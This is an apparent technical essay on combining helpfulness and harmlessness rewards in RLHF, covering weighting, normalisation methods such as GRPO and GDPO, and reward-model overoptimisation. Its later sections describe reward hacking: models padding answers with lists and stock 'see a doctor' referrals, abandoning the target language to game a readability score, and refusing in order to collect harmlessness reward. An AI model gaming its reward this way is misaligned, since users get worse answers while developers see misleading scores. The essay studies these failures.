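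A policy can be optimal at some weight even though setting that weight doesn't guarantee that training will produce it. In one example, the first option scores 0.2 and 0.8 on two goals and the second scores 0.8 and 0.2. Every mixture of the two lies on a straight-line frontier, and all of them have the same weighted sum when w is 0.5. If w moves slightly off 0.5, the best policy is entirely one option or the other. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) shows that the objective with a KL penalty has a single best policy for each weight, which removes the ties. With a very light penalty, though, a small change in w can still produce a large change in behaviour.

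The guarantee is also about averages, so it doesn't protect any single response. Consider three responses to a borderline request, with invented scores between 0 and 1:

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full answer | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Refusal | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Partial, fairly safe answer | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

No other single response dominates the partial answer, but no choice of weights gives it the highest score, because one of the other two always has a weighted average of at least 0.5. A policy that gives the full answer half the time and refuses the other half averages 0.5 on both goals, so it dominates the partial answer, but its users get a harmful answer or a refusal at random. If the weights are equal and the starting policy gives all three responses equally often, the trained policy gives the partial answer about 16% of the time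 at λ = 0.1 and about 0.3% of the time at λ = 0.02.

*Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that, in sequential decision problems with K goals, the best policy under any rule that rewards improvement on every goal is equivalent to a mixture of at most K deterministic Pareto-optimal policies. With helpfulness and harmlessness as the two goals, an assistant that switches between two fixed ways of behaving can therefore be optimal.

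Averaging over prompts can hide harm in the same way. A policy that scores 1 on harmlessness for 99 prompts and −9 on the hundredth averages 0.9, the same as a policy that scores 0.9 on every prompt. If the two policies are equally helpful, they sit at the same point on the chart.

Several recent works state flatly that weighted sums miss parts of the frontier. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) makes this claim about methods that keep the weights fixed, and *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* makes it about alignment in general. These claims are compatible with the theorem because the two rest on different assumptions. The theorem allows every possible random policy. A neural network with a fixed number of parameters may be unable to represent a mixture of two policies that it can represent separately, so its frontier may have dents that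 no choice of weights can reach. Training may also stop short of the best policy the network could represent. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly warns that a related guarantee for training on several goals assumes a convex target and exact optimisation, neither of which holds in real alignment training.

A developer could make up for some of the missed trade-offs by running two models and choosing between them at random, but few would want to, for the reason the borderline request shows. The missed trade-offs therefore seem a smaller worry than compensation, which would remain even with a perfect network and perfect training.

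### Are these scores the right things to add?

The weighted sum is simple, and its weights show the exchange rate between helpfulness and harmlessness. With positive weights, it never ranks a response above one that scores better on both goals. It is also the right rule if each score measures the true amount of benefit or avoided harm on a common scale, and if a fixed amount of one is worth a fixed amount of the other.

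In ordinary RLHF, though, changing the weights on the two scores means retraining the policy. In an economic analysis, *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) concludes that RLHF improves welfare when the objective is stable and well aligned, but that training on one fixed weighting reduces flexibility when there are several objectives or their importance is uncertain. Mixing policies at generation time recovers some of this flexibility but requires running more than one policy for every reply.

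The condition about true benefit and harm is harder to meet. The best support for it comes from *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), which proves that if the Bradley–Terry model is correct and there are enough comparisons, the fitted scores converge to the true ones up to an added constant. The constant doesn't affect the policy. But the "true" score in this proof is whatever quantity generates people's choices, which may not be the amount of good or harm a response does.

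A Bradley–Terry gap reflects how consistently people prefer one response to another. If 95% of red-teamers judge a mildly insulting reply more harmful than a polite one, the gap is 2.94. The gap is also 2.94 if 95% judge a reply with instructions for making a poison more harmful than a refusal. An averaged reward penalizes the insult and the instructions equally, although the instructions could kill someone. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) makes this argument against treating the scores as utilities. It adds that real datasets usually contain only one comparison for each pair of responses, so the frequency of a preference can't be estimated from repeated choices. In its experiments, Bradley–Terry scores poorly predicted people's direct ratings of preference strength.

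The same problem appears at the top of the scale. In another example from Wang and colleagues, two responses beat the reference with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999. If the reference is already good, a person would see little difference between them, but training on the raw score with λ = 1 multiplies the second response's odds against the first by about 10. In an equal-weight sum, the second response's 2.3-unit advantage in raw score could offset a drop in harmlessness from 90% to 47%. A learned reward model is unlikely to distinguish 0.99 from 0.999 reliably, so the assistant could give up real safety for a gain that is mostly noise.

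Annotators' choices may not fit any score. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) studies people who attend to only part of what they compare and otherwise fall back on a default, such as a liking for familiar formats or short answers. A score can fit their choices only if the log-odds add up. If people choose A over B 73% of the time (log-odds of 1) and B over C 73% of the time, they must choose A over C 88% of the time (log-odds of 2). When the log-odds don't add up, training still returns the closest score it can find, which may rank some responses opposite to people's considered judgment. Even when they do add up, the score may measure only the default.

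Each score can still rank responses on its own goal. Adding the scores is harder to justify, because the sum depends on how large the gap between two responses is, and annotators recorded only which response was better. The two models' scores can also differ in spread, which further changes how much helpfulness makes up for a given loss of harmlessness. To justify a sum, annotators would need to judge how much better one response is than another, on a single scale that covers both an unhelpful answer that wastes an afternoon and a harmful one that leads to a poisoning.

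## When does equal weighting give the two goals equal influence?

Multiplying both scores by 0.5 gives them the same nominal weight. Their effective weight, the influence each score has on which responses rank higher, also depends on how much the score varies among responses to the same prompt. If the helpfulness scores for a prompt differ by 3 points and the harmlessness scores by 0.1, helpfulness determines the result of nearly every comparison.

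Equal weights give helpfulness and harmlessness equal influence only if the two reward models' scores have the same spread, annotators labelled both goals equally reliably, both reward models are valid on every prompt, the goals are equally easy to improve, and the same weights suit every prompt. Ordinary training does not guarantee any of these conditions.

### Scores with unequal spread

Suppose an assistant produces three responses to a borderline request, such as a question about mixing two medicines. The scores are invented.

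| Response | r_help | r_harm | Plain average | Helpfulness doubled | Harmlessness doubled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full answer | 2 | −1.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | −0.5 |
| Careful partial answer | 1 | 0 | **0.5** | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Refusal | −2 | 2 | 0 | −1.0 | **1.0** |

The partial answer has the highest plain average. Doubling every helpfulness score puts the full answer first, and doubling every harmlessness score puts the refusal first, though neither model's ranking of the three changes. The partial answer wins only while a point of harmlessness counts for between 0.67 and 1.5 times as much as a point of helpfulness, and the doublings change that ratio to 0.5 and 2.

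Adding a constant to every harmlessness score does not change the relative influence of the two goals, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt, because each response is compared only with other responses to the same prompt.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked out how spread affects training when GRPO calculates its advantages from a sum of rewards. For two rewards with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ across the responses, their theorem gives

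Corr(r₁, A) = (σ₁ + ρσ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂)

where A is the advantage. The formula assumes a very large group. A correlation of 1 means that training follows the reward exactly, and 0 means that training ignores it. If the rewards are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98.

Helpfulness and harmlessness scores are often negatively correlated, which makes the imbalance worse. With standard deviations of 1 and 2 and a correlation of −0.5, the narrower score's correlation with the advantage is 0 and the wider score's is 0.87. If the wider score's standard deviation increases further, the narrower score's correlation with the advantage becomes negative and training starts to lower that score, even though it has half the nominal weight.

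Ichihara and colleagues observed this in machine translation. They rewarded small language models equally for accuracy and readability, and in the Japanese runs they tracked, the readability score had the larger spread. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters produced more readable but less accurate translations, and in one case it stopped writing Japanese because simple English scored well on the readability formula. When the same model was trained with GRPO to translate into Chinese, 68.7% of its outputs were not in Chinese, up from 14.7% before training. Standardising each reward separately cut this to 5.6%. The readability formula was also a badly designed reward, and adding a large penalty for non-Chinese text cut GRPO's figure to 1.2% without changing the normalisation.

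In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) found the same imbalance when training models on mathematics. Their two rewards, each with a weight of 0.5, measured how many sampled answers agreed and how confident the model was in its own words. When they added the rewards before normalising, the confidence reward's gradient was roughly ten times as large as the agreement reward's, and accuracy fell.

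### Noisy labels shrink the scores

Label quality also affects the spread of scores, because the gap between two Bradley–Terry scores reflects how consistently annotators prefer one response to the other. Suppose annotators mark the wrong response in a random fraction ε of comparisons. A true preference rate of p then appears in the data as ε + (1 − 2ε)p, so the reward model learns a smaller score gap.

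If two responses have a true reward gap of 2, the better one is preferred 88% of the time. With 10% of the labels wrong, the recorded rate falls to 80% and the fitted gap to 1.42. With 20% wrong, the fitted gap is 0.99. Larger gaps shrink proportionally more. At 20% errors, a true gap of 4 becomes 1.32, and no fitted gap can exceed 1.39.

If harmlessness labels are noisier than helpfulness labels, an equal average therefore favours helpfulness. The effect may be modest, because annotators in the Peking University data agreed with each other almost as often on safety as on helpfulness. If random mistakes caused all the disagreement, their error rates would be about 21% on safety and 19% on helpfulness, which would limit the gaps to 1.31 and 1.44 respectively.

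A less reliable score arguably should count for less, but the size of this discount depends on the annotators' accuracy, not on how much harmlessness matters. The spread also depends on how the reward model was trained. Widening the score gap on a pair that the model already ranks correctly still lowers the Bradley–Terry loss, so longer training can increase a score's effective weight without improving its rankings.

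### Normalising after or before combining

Developers often normalise rewards, but the effect depends on whether they do it before or after combining them. For Llama 2, Meta whitened the combined score (subtracted the mean and divided by the standard deviation) to stabilise training and balance the score against the KL penalty. Whitening rescales the total, so it can't change which response scores highest. In the table above, the full answer would still win after whitening if the helpfulness scores were doubled. GRPO also standardises rewards after combining them, so it has the same limit.

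Standardising each score within the group before adding them removes the differences in spread. In the example, the full answer, partial answer and refusal then have helpfulness scores of 0.98, 0.39 and −1.37, and harmlessness scores of −1.16, −0.12 and 1.28. Their averages are −0.09, 0.14 and −0.05. Doubling a column of raw scores doubles its standard deviation, so the standardised scores stay the same and the partial answer wins in every case. Ichihara and colleagues prove this in general, and show that both rewards then have the same correlation with the advantage. For two rewards whose correlation with each other is ρ, that value is √((1 + ρ)/2), which is 0.71 if they are uncorrelated and 0.5 if ρ = −0.5.

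The drawback of standardising is that a response's score then depends on which other responses the model happened to sample. If the group also contains a garbled reply with scores of −8 on helpfulness and 0 on harmlessness, the plain average still picks the partial answer. After standardising, the refusal wins, with a summed score of 1.44 against 0.61 for the partial answer, because the garbled reply widens the spread of helpfulness scores so much that the refusal's is no longer especially low.

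Equal influence can also mean the model learns very little. Ichihara and colleagues trained a Qwen model on a learned reward model that favours long answers and a length reward that favours answers close to a reference length. With GRPO, the reward-model score rose from 5.55 to 5.81 and the length score fell from 0.42 to 0.36. When the rewards were standardised separately, the scores ended at 5.51 and 0.44, almost where they had started. They consider this the right outcome when two important rewards conflict, but a developer who wanted a more helpful assistant might disagree.

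### What GDPO adds

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Nvidia, also standardises each reward within the group, then multiplies the standardised scores by the chosen weights and adds them. It then normalises the sum across the whole training batch so that it doesn't grow with the number of rewards.

They argue that normalising rewards after combining them discards information, an effect they call reward collapse. Suppose a model samples two responses, and each response can earn 0 or 1 on each of two rewards. If the totals are 0 and 1, GRPO's advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. Totals of 0 and 2, or of 1 and 2, give the same advantages, so a response that earns both rewards gets no more credit than one that earns a single reward. GDPO gives −0.71 and 0.71 for totals of 0 and 1, but −1.41 and 1.41 for totals of 0 and 2.

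GDPO doesn't recover every distinction that GRPO loses, though. Liu and colleagues also mention a group of three responses that each total 1, because two earned one reward and the third earned the other. GDPO gives each reward non-zero advantages here, but the two advantages for each response are equal and opposite, so at equal weights they add up to zero, as in GRPO.

Learned reward models give continuous scores that rarely tie, so the collapse matters less for helpfulness and harmlessness. GDPO has its own collapse when a group contains only two responses. Each standardised score is then 0.71 or −0.71, however large the gap between the responses. When the two goals disagree, their scores cancel exactly, even if one response is slightly more helpful and far more harmful. Larger groups reduce this problem.

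Liu and colleagues compared GDPO and GRPO on three kinds of task. For tool calling, where a model must call external programs correctly, they trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Averaged over five runs, the smaller model's accuracy on a public benchmark was 32.81% with GDPO and 30.18% with GRPO, and it used the correct format 80.66% of the time with GDPO and 76.33% with GRPO. The larger model gained less than 2 percentage points in accuracy and less than 1 in format from using GDPO instead of GRPO. When Liu and colleagues ran GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, the smaller model never produced the correct format, as one would expect when the correctness reward has six times the range of the format reward.

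On mathematics, they rewarded three models for answering correctly and for staying within 4,000 tokens, then tested them on five benchmarks. GDPO produced fewer over-long answers than GRPO in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Its accuracy was higher in 10 and tied in one. On AIME, a hard competition set, every trained model was less accurate than before training. The 7-billion-parameter model fell from 55.4% to 50.2% with GRPO and to 53.1% with GDPO.

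On coding tasks, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO passed 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points more test cases than one trained with GRPO when the rewards covered correctness and length. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, the pass rates were nearly equal, but the GDPO model produced fewer over-long answers and fewer bugs. For example, 2.5% of its answers to one set of competition problems had bugs, compared with 3.9% for GRPO.

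None of these tasks involves helpfulness or harmlessness. A program can check every reward in them, so a difference in reward always reflects a real difference between two responses, and dividing by a small standard deviation never enlarges a reward model's error.

### Goals that are not equally easy

Standardising gives two rewards the same scale, but one goal can still be much easier to satisfy. In the mathematics runs, where shortening an answer is easier than solving the problem, both methods reached nearly the maximum length reward within about 100 steps, while the correctness reward fell.

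Liu and colleagues then lowered the weight on length while keeping the weight on correctness at 1. Weights of 0.75 and 0.5 changed the share of over-long AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose only at 0.25. Even a reduced length reward is probably enough to shorten the answers until they all stay within the limit. After that, they all earn the same length reward, so its weight has no effect.

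To address this, they gave the length reward only for correct answers. More generally, the easier reward counts only when the harder one passes a threshold. With GDPO, the 7-billion-parameter model then scored 57.7% on AIME, up from 55.4% before training, and the share of over-long answers fell from 85.6% to 12.3%. With GRPO, it scored 53.3%, and 29.2% of its answers were too long. The effect of changing the length weight also became predictable, since lowering it from 1.0 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of over-long answers.

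Harmlessness is often the easier goal for an assistant, since a flat refusal meets it. Rewarding harmlessness only when a response is helpful would stop the assistant from earning reward for refusing safe requests, but it would also remove the reward for refusing dangerous ones.

A goal can also have almost no influence because the model already scores near the maximum on it. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) measures harmlessness with an off-the-shelf toxicity classifier. On prompts from the Peking University dataset, the model scored 0.999 out of 1 before training, because the classifier detects toxic language and most unsafe answers are politely worded. A helpfulness reward that grows with length up to 120 words can vary across most of the range from 0 to 1, so at equal weights it would account for almost all the differences in combined reward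 between answers.

### Equal weights on helpfulness and safety

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared GRPO with GDPO in *GD²PO*, averaging helpfulness and harmlessness scores over three sets of test prompts. The two methods were effectively tied on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with averages of 5.756 for GRPO and 5.760 for GDPO. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, GRPO averaged 5.425 and GDPO 5.600, and GDPO scored higher on both goals on every set. They don't report run-to-run variation for these figures.

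Their own method also drops any response whose two standardised scores have opposite signs. This raised the averages to 5.808 and 5.703. In the three-response example, it would drop all three responses, since each is above average on one goal and below average on the other. The assistant would therefore learn nothing from a borderline request, where the choice of weights matters most.

*ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) gives helpfulness and safety weights of 1 and 1. It adjusts each score using fixed statistics from 512 held-out prompts, then subtracts the score's mean within each group of four responses. It then divides both scores by the standard deviation of their sum over a training minibatch, rather than standardising each score separately within each prompt.

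ORPG also keeps the two goals separate until a later stage. It calculates a gradient for each goal, which is the change to the model's parameters that would raise that goal's score fastest. If the two gradients point in broadly similar directions, ORPG brings their sizes closer together before adding them, because a goal with a much larger gradient dominates the update even when the weights and scales are equal. If they point in opposite directions, ORPG removes from each gradient the part that works against the other.

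Fang and colleagues started from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and averaged the scores over three sets of test prompts and three runs.

| Training method | Usefulness | Harmlessness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 5.107 | 6.411 |
| GDPO | 5.174 | 6.435 |
| GD²PO | 5.168 | 6.458 |
| Common scale, gradients simply added | 5.193 | 6.695 |
| ORPG | 5.589 | 6.904 |

Most of ORPG's gain came from evening out gradients that pointed in similar directions. Removing that step lowered usefulness by 0.378 and harmlessness by 0.193, while removing the rule for opposing gradients lowered them by only 0.026 and 0.045. The two gradients agreed on average for most of training, so at least in these runs, unequal influence was a bigger problem than direct conflict.

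Both papers report scores from the same reward models used in training, so their results can't distinguish a better assistant from one that has learned to exploit the reward models. This matters especially for ORPG because Fang and colleagues switched off the KL penalty in the helpfulness and safety runs. Without that penalty, the policy can move further from its starting point and gain more reward without giving better answers.

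### When every response is safe

Most requests to an assistant are harmless, and all the sampled responses to such a request may be safe. The harmlessness scores will then differ only slightly, mainly because of noise in the reward model. Dividing the scores by their standard deviation within this group of responses enlarges the differences until they count for as much as real differences in helpfulness.

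Here are four safe answers to an ordinary question, again with invented scores. The last column adds the two standardised scores.

| Response | r_help | r_harm | Plain average | Standardised sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.5 | 1.52 | 1.01 | **0.25** |
| B | 1.0 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 0.00 |
| C | 2.0 | 1.47 | **1.74** | 0.03 |
| D | 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.01 | −0.28 |

Under the plain average, C scores highest, and it is the most helpful answer by one point. After standardising, A scores highest because its harmlessness score is 0.05 above C's, even though A is 1.5 points less helpful. The 0.05 gap corresponds to a 51% chance that an annotator would judge A less harmful than C.

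*RAGEN-2* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, gives a mathematical version of this objection for a single reward. It shows that when training divides by the group's standard deviation, the lower limit on the noise variance in each update is inversely proportional to the variance of the reward for that prompt, other things being equal.

Systematic errors may be a worse problem than noise. Some harmlessness models consistently misjudge safe prompts that sound dangerous, as Tanwar and Atanasova's harmlessness-only models did. Standardising gives such a model full influence even on prompts where its raw scores differ very little. It would also raise the toxicity classifier's influence on the result from almost none to half, even though the classifier would still measure the wrong thing.

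Dividing by the standard deviation is useful when the difference between responses is real. If harmful responses get a harmlessness reward of 0 and safe ones get 1, a single harmful response in a group of 16 has a standardised score of −3.9. If half the group were harmful, each harmful response would score only −1. GDPO produced fewer over-long answers than GRPO in every mathematics test, probably because it penalises rare violations heavily.

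The evidence on whether the amplified noise matters in practice is indirect. Both *GD²PO* and *ORPG* used training prompts from Alpaca, a set of general instructions in which few requests are likely to be dangerous. If the noise mattered much, GDPO should have done badly in these experiments, yet it matched or beat GRPO. However, the reward models that produced the noise were also used to grade the results, so a policy that had learned to follow the noise would have appeared to improve.

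The closest thing to a direct test is the version of ORPG that adds the two gradients. It uses a common scale, so a tiny harmlessness gap stays tiny. It scored 0.26 higher than GDPO on harmlessness, about three times the variation between its own runs, and about the same on usefulness. That counts against standardising within each prompt. But the objection to standardising predicts a loss of usefulness on safe prompts, and the difference appeared in harmlessness. ORPG also differs from GDPO in limiting the size of each update separately for each goal.

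Developers can avoid the problem by measuring each score's spread once, over many prompts, and dividing the score by that fixed number. When Ichihara and colleagues tried this for translation, it kept the readability reward from dominating almost as effectively as standardising within each group did. They concluded that having a reasonable scale matters more than where it comes from. But their fixed numbers came from one year's translation data, and they found that other data had a different spread, which made learning unstable.

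The arbitrary constant in each prompt's Bradley–Terry scores matters again here, because it can inflate the measured spread. If a harmlessness model's scores are around 10 for one prompt and around −10 for another, the spread across prompts is huge even if responses to the same prompt differ by only 2 points. Dividing by that spread would give harmlessness almost no influence. The developer should therefore subtract each prompt's mean before measuring the spread.

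Another option is to add a larger constant to the standard deviation before dividing. Fang and colleagues add 0.000001 in their mathematics runs, which prevents division by zero but leaves the amplification as it is. Adding 0.5 would keep the harmlessness scores in the table above close to zero, and C would win. But the result would again depend on the scale of the raw scores, and standardising was meant to remove that dependence.

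### One weight for every prompt

With raw scores, the effective weight changes from prompt to prompt even though the nominal weight is fixed. Harmlessness has little influence on a request for a poem if all the poems get similar harmlessness scores, and much more on a request for instructions for making poison. This variation is often desirable, but standardising scores within each prompt removes it, so harmlessness has equal influence on both requests.

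Developers may also want to weight the goals unequally. Ichihara and colleagues caution that equal weights can be a problem when one goal matters more than the other, as with safety and style, or when one reward model is less reliable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends standardising helpfulness and safety separately and then giving safety twice the weight, because harmful content is a much worse failure than a mediocre answer, but it reports no test of this advice.

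That rule would change the result for the question about mixing medicines. With standardised scores and double weight on harmlessness, the refusal scores 1.18, the partial answer 0.16 and the full answer −1.34. The partial answer scores highest only if the harmlessness weight is between 0.56 and 1.27 times the helpfulness weight. A ratio of 2 may be right for a request about poisons, where a refusal is often the best response. But if that ratio applied to every prompt, the assistant would also refuse someone who only wants to know whether two medicines are safe to take together.

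## How can an averaged reward be gamed?

A reward model's score is only a prediction of what people prefer, and training rewards an assistant for anything that raises the score, including exploiting mistakes in the prediction. If training goes on for long enough, the score can keep rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call overoptimisation. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. An averaged reward contains the errors of two reward models, and a false gain on one goal can offset a real loss on the other.

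### How score and quality separate

Tracking real quality throughout training would take a huge number of human comparisons, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. Gao and colleagues trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of the pairs. They then optimised a language model against a proxy, using either best-of-k sampling or PPO, and recorded the gold score during optimisation.

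The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Two formulas fit the gold score well, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

Best-of-k: R(d) = d · (α − β·d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β·log d)

R is the gain in gold score since the start. The coefficient α describes how fast quality improves early on, and β how strongly errors in the proxy reduce it. The best-of-k curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-k formula from data on up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000.

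Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Enlarging the policy from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters barely changed the KL divergence at which quality peaked.

A KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence but left the gold score at that divergence unchanged, so it had much the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on their training settings.

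Their setup probably understates how severe the problem is in practice. The gold model labels consistently and has the same architecture as the proxies, whereas people disagree with each other and sometimes choose an answer that only looks good. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) adds that other researchers have found the same rise and fall in direct policy optimisation, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

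### One stopping point for two goals

Gao and colleagues tracked a single measure of quality, but a developer who averages two scores must track two measures and stop training at the same point for both. Suppose that true helpfulness and true harmlessness both follow the best-of-k formula as the developer samples more responses and keeps the one with the highest average. In this invented example, α is 1 for both goals, and β is 0.2 for helpfulness and 0.5 for harmlessness, because the harmlessness model has more errors to exploit.

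| Samples per prompt | KL divergence | True helpfulness gain | True harmlessness gain | Average of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 1.02 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 1.20 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 1.25 | −0.63 | 0.31 |

The average is highest at 20 samples, when harmlessness has already passed its peak. At 150 samples the assistant is no safer than before, yet the average has dropped only from 0.71 to 0.60, because the gain in helpfulness offsets most of the loss in harmlessness. No single stopping point is best for both goals, and a developer can see this only by measuring them separately.

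In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) report what they believe was the first study of overoptimisation in a composite reward. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write the next line of an everyday conversation, using two rewards. One was METEOR, a formula that measures how closely the wording matches a reference reply. The other came from a classifier that checked whether the reply had the same intent as the reference, such as asking a question or giving information. To estimate true quality, they averaged other automatic measures of vocabulary and variety.

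When they trained on either reward alone, quality rose and then fell. They call the score at the turning point the proxy point. To find the best combination of the two scores, they used all these runs to fit a surface that gives quality as a function of both scores. Quality on this surface peaked at a different pair of scores from the two proxy points found separately. Policies that aimed for this joint point also ended up better than policies that aimed for the separate ones.

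Moskovitz and colleagues attribute the difference to correlation between the rewards. This makes sense, because raising one of two correlated scores also moves the other, so the value at which a score stops being useful depends on what else the training rewards. But they tested only one pair of rewards and never varied the correlation. The experiment shows that a developer can't safely set a limit for each score in isolation, but not whether the limits for helpfulness and harmlessness would rise or fall when training combines them.

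To prevent this, they kept the policy as close as possible to the starting model while holding each score at its joint proxy point, rather than maximising the scores. They adjusted the weight on each score during training to keep it there. This gave better final quality than PPO with fixed weights, even though they had picked those weights from 10 trial runs, and it was more stable when they trained for three times as long. Quality levelled off too soon when they set the targets 10% below the joint proxy points, and overoptimisation returned when they set them 10% above.

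The method needs some measure of true quality to locate the targets. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) re-implements it with a learned reward model, and also finds the turning point by comparing scores with those of a gold model. With two goals, a developer would need a trustworthy measure of each, and such a measure, if it existed, would probably make a better reward than the proxy.

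### Routes to a false gain

The simplest way for a policy to game an averaged reward is to raise whichever score is easier to raise, which can work even if neither reward model is flawed. On a sensitive request, this usually means replying more cautiously. Anthropic's 2022 assistant learned to recommend therapy in this way, though it was trained with a single reward model. On an ordinary request, nearly every reply is safe, so the policy can increase its reward more by looking helpful.

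Another way to game the average is to exploit a flaw in one of the reward models. Wang and colleagues measured one such shortcut for each goal. For helpfulness, they counted replies written as lists. For harmlessness, they noticed that the policy gave similar answers to different questions as it moved away from its starting point. They grouped the replies of one strongly optimised policy by topic, and the main theme was advice to talk to a professional. They then searched for replies containing any of seven words, such as "therapist", "doctor", "lawyer" and "police".

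Policies trained on the raw scores used both shortcuts, while policies trained on scores that level off once a response is good enough used them much less. The word search is crude, since telling someone to see a doctor is sometimes the best advice. Wang and colleagues also took these counts from policies trained on one goal at a time. But when they trained on the weighted sum of the two scores, they still found that performance decayed at high KL divergence. They measured performance by how often a separate model judged a reply better than the starting policy's on both goals.

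An average can reward both shortcuts at once. Here are three replies to someone who asks how to sleep better, with invented scores:

| Reply | r_help | r_harm | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good answer in plain prose | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.85 |
| "You should talk to a doctor", and nothing more | −0.5 | 1.2 | 0.35 |
| The same good answer as a bulleted list, ending with advice to see a doctor | 2.1 | 0.8 | 1.45 |

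The helpfulness score protects against the bare referral, which scores badly because it has no content. It does not protect against the third reply, whose padding lowers neither score. Even if the list and the referral add nothing for this user, the padded reply gets an extra 0.6 in reward, and training with λ = 0.5 multiplies its odds against the plain reply by about 3.3. Training on an average therefore tends to favour shortcuts that the policy can add to a normal answer over shortcuts that replace the answer.

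### Prompts that the reward model has not seen

A third kind of error appears when a reward model scores text unlike its training data. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers are always better. It may learn that length is always good, and the policy will then write answers far longer than any the annotators saw. Gao and colleagues suspect that errors like this cause most of the eventual fall in quality.

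Averaging separate helpfulness and harmlessness models makes gaming more likely, because each model is trained on its own kind of conversation but scores every response during policy training. In the combined runs by Wang and colleagues, for example, the harmlessness model was trained on red-team conversations, while all the prompts for policy training came from the helpfulness dataset. The harmlessness model therefore supplied part of the reward for ordinary requests, which were rare in its own training data.

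Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, tested existing defences on unfamiliar prompts. They trained reward models on one preference dataset, took the optimisation prompts from another, and judged the results with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. The policy and reward models were all 2-billion-parameter versions of Gemma.

None of the existing defences worked under both kinds of optimisation:

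- GRM, which also trains the reward model to generate text, gave rising gold scores with PPO and falling ones with best-of-k.
- ODIN, which learns separate scores for quality and length, gave slightly rising gold scores with best-of-k and falling ones with PPO.
- Averaging an ordinary reward model with one that scores attributes such as helpfulness and verbosity gave steadily rising gold scores. With best-of-k, though, it did worse than the ordinary model alone, because the attribute model was weaker and dragged the average down.

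Zhang and colleagues then trained one shared network to produce both kinds of score. This version, SMORM, did better than all the others with both PPO and best-of-k. Using only the ordinary score from the shared network worked about as well as averaging it with the attribute scores, so most of the benefit seems to come from training on both kinds of label rather than from the averaging.

They argue that using several attributes makes a reward harder to game because the policy can't raise the total by improving helpfulness and ignoring verbosity. But an average does allow this if the gain in helpfulness is large enough. The argument works better when the attributes overlap, since a reply that only seems helpful will often also look incorrect or incoherent. Their list of attributes doesn't include harmlessness, which has much less in common with helpfulness than correctness does.

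### Why the other goal's model is a weak check

When all the reward models in an ensemble predict the same target, averaging dilutes one model's mistake. If one of five models overrates a reply by 2 points because it uses bullet points, the average rises by only 0.4. In an equal average of a helpfulness model and a harmlessness model, the same flaw in the helpfulness model adds a full point. The harmlessness model doesn't correct it, because it learned from comparisons of which reply was more harmful, and bullet points rarely affected that choice.

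Random errors show the same difference. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy score that equals true quality plus independent noise. When training selects responses with high proxy scores, the real share of the gain is

Var(true quality) / ( Var(true quality) + Var(noise) )

if both are normally distributed. The table applies the formula to sums of scores. Each true score has a variance of 1, and each model's errors have a variance of 0.5 and are independent of everything else.

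| Scores added together | Variance of the true part | Variance of the errors | Real share of the gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One model | 1 | 0.5 | 67% |
| Two models of the same goal | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Five models of the same goal | 25 | 2.5 | 91% |
| Two unrelated goals | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| Two goals with a correlation of −0.5 | 1 | 1 | 50% |

When reward models measure the same goal, adding them together increases the true part of the reward faster than the errors. Adding models of two unrelated goals gives no such advantage. If the goals conflict, the sum is worse than a single model, because the true differences between responses partly cancel while the errors still add up. Helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict in this way, so half of the policy's gain in averaged reward could be error even when each model is fairly accurate.

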